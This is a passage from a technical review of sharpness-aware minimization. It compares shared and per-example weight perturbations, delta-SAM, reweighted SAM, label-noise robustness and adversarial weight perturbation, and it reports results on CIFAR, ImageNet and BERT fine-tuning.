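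Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, also tested shifts that did not depend on the current batch. They recorded SAM's shifts in one training run and computed the mean and standard deviation of each weight's shift over ten consecutive batches. In a new run, they drew random shifts with those statistics. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, this raised validation accuracy from 78.1% to at most 78.6%, whereas SAM reached 80.5%.

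The replayed shifts no longer matched the current weights or the current batch, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the batch. A random shift of the same length as SAM's also failed, reaching 76.5% compared with 76.7% for ordinary training with the same penalty on large weights. Much larger random noise reached 80.1%, but the network classified only 95.7% of its training images correctly, compared with almost 100% under SAM.

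### Two explanations that failed

SAM's usual single gradient step finds a poorer maximum for large groups. To check whether this explains the advantage of small groups, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten steps instead of one, using groups of 256 and groups of 4. Test error hardly changed, whereas the extra steps should have helped the large groups catch up if poor maximisation were the cause. On CIFAR-10, the best radius fell from 0.1 to 0.05, presumably because a better search increases the loss more within the same radius.

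Batch normalization could also explain why smaller groups did better. When each group passes through the network separately, its mean and standard deviation are computed from fewer images and are noisier, and this noise can improve accuracy on new data. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced batch normalization with group normalization. With batches of 256, groups of 4 still did significantly better than groups of 256 on both datasets, and the improvement grew steadily as group size decreased from 256 to 4.

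They proposed instead that group size affects which solution training reaches, as in their theory of sparse solutions. In a diagonal linear network, training with a separate shift for each example clearly improved predictions on new data, while training with one shared shift did about as well as ordinary training. But in a small ReLU network trained on only 12 points, there was no substantial difference between shared and separate shifts.

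### A flatter network with higher test error

Small groups might still help by making the network flatter, but flatness did not reliably predict test error when Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured m-sharpness with $m=128$. All the networks they compared fit their training data perfectly.

| Training | Sharpness | CIFAR-10 test error (%) | CIFAR-100 test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, batches of 1,024 | Lower | 6.80 | 28.31 |
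| Ordinary, batches of 128 | Higher | 6.17 | 25.06 |

The flatter network made more errors on both datasets. The rows differ in both batch size and training method, so the comparison does not show that SAM did harm. At equal batch sizes, SAM's networks were flatter and more accurate. But with batches of 1,024 and one shift per batch, SAM's improvement was only about 0.2 points, too little to make up for the disadvantage of large batches.

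### Approximating separate shifts with a weighted batch

Shifting the weights separately for each example requires a separate copy of them for each. Zhou and colleagues' method, $\delta$-SAM, looks for a single shift that would change the update in much the same way as the separate shifts.

Let $g_i$ and $H_i$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on example $i$. SAM gives that example the shift $v_i=r\,g_i/\|g_i\|$, which changes its gradient by about $H_iv_i$. Zhou and colleagues assume that each loss curves only along its own gradient, so that $H_i=a_i\,g_ig_i^{\top}$ with $a_i>0$. This is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Over a batch of $m$ examples, separate shifts then change the average gradient by

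$$\frac1m\sum_i H_iv_i\;=\;\frac rm\sum_i a_i\|g_i\|\,g_i.$$

Apart from the factor $r$, the right side is the gradient of a batch loss in which example $i$ has weight $c_i=a_i\|g_i\|$. $\delta$-SAM computes this gradient, scales it to length $r$ and adds it to the model's weights, using the same shift for the whole batch. It then updates the model using the unweighted loss at the shifted weights.

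To estimate $c_i$ cheaply, $\delta$-SAM moves the weights by a random vector $u$ in both directions and compares the losses:

$$c_i\;\propto\;\frac{|\ell_i(w+u)+\ell_i(w-u)-2\ell_i(w)|}{|\ell_i(w+u)-\ell_i(w-u)|}.$$

The numerator reflects curvature and the denominator reflects slope. A lower limit on the denominator prevents division by zero. The estimate needs three loss evaluations but no extra gradient, which makes $\delta$-SAM about 18% slower than SAM on average.

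The rank-one assumption is exact for logistic regression without input attacks, but it is only an approximation for most networks. Zhou and colleagues call the matrix positive definite, which would require curvature in every direction, but a rank-one matrix has curvature in only one. Their proof still holds because the weighted gradient is a combination of the $g_i$, so the average loss curves along that gradient unless the gradient is zero.

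The guarantee proved for $\delta$-SAM is fairly weak. The change that $\delta$-SAM makes to the gradient lies within 90° of the change from using a separate shift for each example, but it need not be closer than SAM's.

- With gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, separate shifts change the average gradient in the direction $(4,1)$. Plain SAM also gives $(4,1)$, while $\delta$-SAM gives $(16,1)$.
- With gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1.2,0)$, separate shifts change it in the direction $(1,0)$. $\delta$-SAM gives the same direction, while plain SAM gives the opposite one, because its shift follows the longer gradient.

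Reweighting can therefore help when the examples' gradients conflict, but it can also make a good approximation worse.

### A direct comparison on language tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared all the versions by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on two small tasks. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences have the same meaning, and in RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the table, risk is the average loss when each example has its own worst-case weight shift of size 0.05, and accuracy is the median of five runs.

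| Training | MRPC risk | MRPC accuracy (%) | RTE risk | RTE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.93 | 84.6 | 2.97 | 67.9 |
| SAM, one shift per batch | 0.62 | 86.8 | 0.78 | 68.6 |
| $\delta$-SAM | 0.59 | 87.5 | 0.75 | 69.3 |
| Separate shift for each example | 0.50 | 88.2 | 0.65 | 70.0 |

Risk falls and accuracy rises at every step down the table, though not proportionally. On MRPC, one shared shift achieved 92% of the reduction in risk that separate shifts did, but only 61% of the gain in accuracy.

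The differences in accuracy are small for datasets of this size. MRPC's development set has 408 sentence pairs, so the 1.4-point difference between shared and separate shifts is about six pairs. On RTE, the best of five runs with $\delta$-SAM scored 72.2%, higher than the best with separate shifts, at 71.5%.

Training with a separate shift for each example took about seven times as long as $\delta$-SAM with batches of 16, so the comparison covers only two small datasets. On the full set of eight language tasks, Zhou and colleagues tested only the faster methods. BERT's average score, using the best of five runs, rose from 82.9 with ordinary training to 83.9 with SAM and 84.7 with $\delta$-SAM. The advantage over SAM was larger on the smaller datasets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be because longer training on the larger datasets narrows the difference between shared and separate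 shifts, or because small datasets need more help with generalization.

### Which examples should count most?

*Unveiling m-Sharpness* proposes a different weighting, called reweighted SAM. Example $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda\|g_i\|}$, so a larger $\lambda$ gives examples with long gradients more influence on the shift. The method estimates each gradient's length from the change in loss after one small random shift. It was 12% to 18% slower than SAM on three networks.

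For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, reweighted SAM reached 79.31%, compared with 78.90% for plain SAM and 80.72% for groups of 8. Reweighting therefore gave less than a quarter of the improvement that groups of 8 gave over plain SAM, but it required only a fraction of the computation. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.67% with ordinary training, 77.16% with SAM and 77.37% with reweighting.

$\delta$-SAM and reweighted SAM can favour opposite examples. In logistic regression with inputs of equal length, $\delta$-SAM weights each example in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so examples the model gets right count more. Reweighted SAM gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, because they have larger gradients. Both methods usually outperform plain SAM, so their success does not show which examples a shared perturbation should target.

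The choice between shared and per-example weight perturbations is especially important when some labels are wrong. In *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. SAM with a separate perturbation for each example reached a best test accuracy 17 points higher than ordinary training did.

In logistic regression, the benefit can be traced to how separate shifts change each example's influence on the update. If a separate shift lowers each margin by 1, the gradient becomes 2.5 times as long for an example with margin 3 but only 3% longer for an example with margin −3. Training fits correctly labelled examples first, so separate shifts keep those examples influential for longer and delay the fitting of wrong labels. One shared shift gave no improvement over ordinary training in this model.

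A different mechanism dominated in deep networks. Baek and colleagues split each example's gradient into the prediction error and the sensitivity of the output to the weights. SAM kept nearly all of its benefit when they perturbed only the sensitivity, but little when they perturbed only the error. For a two-layer linear network, they showed that perturbing the sensitivity acts roughly like a penalty on the last layer's weights and on the values entering that layer.

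### The conflict with the "global" argument

In ordinary training, weight perturbation generally works less well when larger groups of examples share one shift. This suggests that its benefit does not come from having one shift cover many examples. It does not show that shared weight changes are harmless, because training against separate shifts also limits the damage that a shared one can do.

Behdin and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which reflects sharpness when the whole dataset shares one weight shift. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the eigenvalue was 92 after ordinary training, 30 after training with one shift per batch of 512, and 17 with one shift per group of 16. Training with smaller groups thus gave more protection against a shift shared by the whole dataset.

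Differences in radius probably do not explain why small groups did better in ordinary training. The best radius depends on $m$, which could make these comparisons unfair to Wu's argument. With perpendicular gradients of equal length, a group of 256 needs a radius eight times as large as a group of 4 to produce the same average rise in loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed for this by choosing the best radius from values between 0.025 and 0.4, a 16-fold range, and small groups still did better.

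AWP's results are consistent with the SAM experiments, because a batch falls between one example and the whole dataset. AWP computes its weight shift from 128 images, about 0.26% of CIFAR-10's training set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a clear benefit from SAM at the same group size. The AWP experiments show that a shift shared by 128 examples can help, but they do not show that it helps more than a shift shared by 8.

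The most serious reply is that adversarial losses may behave differently. In the linear classifier, shifting the weights separately for each example matched attacking the inputs. If deep networks are similar, the input attack already provides much of the benefit of separate weight shifts, and a shared shift might add more.

Small groups may also improve robustness to attack. Yu and colleagues prevented robust overfitting with weight perturbations computed from easy images, and per-example perturbations would give each of those images a full-sized perturbation of its own. In logistic regression, per-example perturbations also increase the influence of easy examples most. But smaller groups would also make the perturbation stronger at the same size limit. Yu and colleagues attribute the harm from large weight perturbations to the network's limited capacity, which it must divide between resisting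 changes to its weights and to its inputs. A small-group version of AWP might therefore need a lower limit.

A brief literature search found no experiment that varies $m$ in adversarial training. The closest is Yu's, which changes only the images that determine the shift.

Such an experiment should not take too long to run, because the input attack can still process the whole batch at once. If each of the ten attack gradients takes as long as one of SAM's two gradients, the ResNet-18 timings imply that AWP with groups of 8 would take about three times as long as standard AWP, and AWP with groups of 16 about twice as long. With group normalization, changing the group size would not also change the network's normalization statistics.
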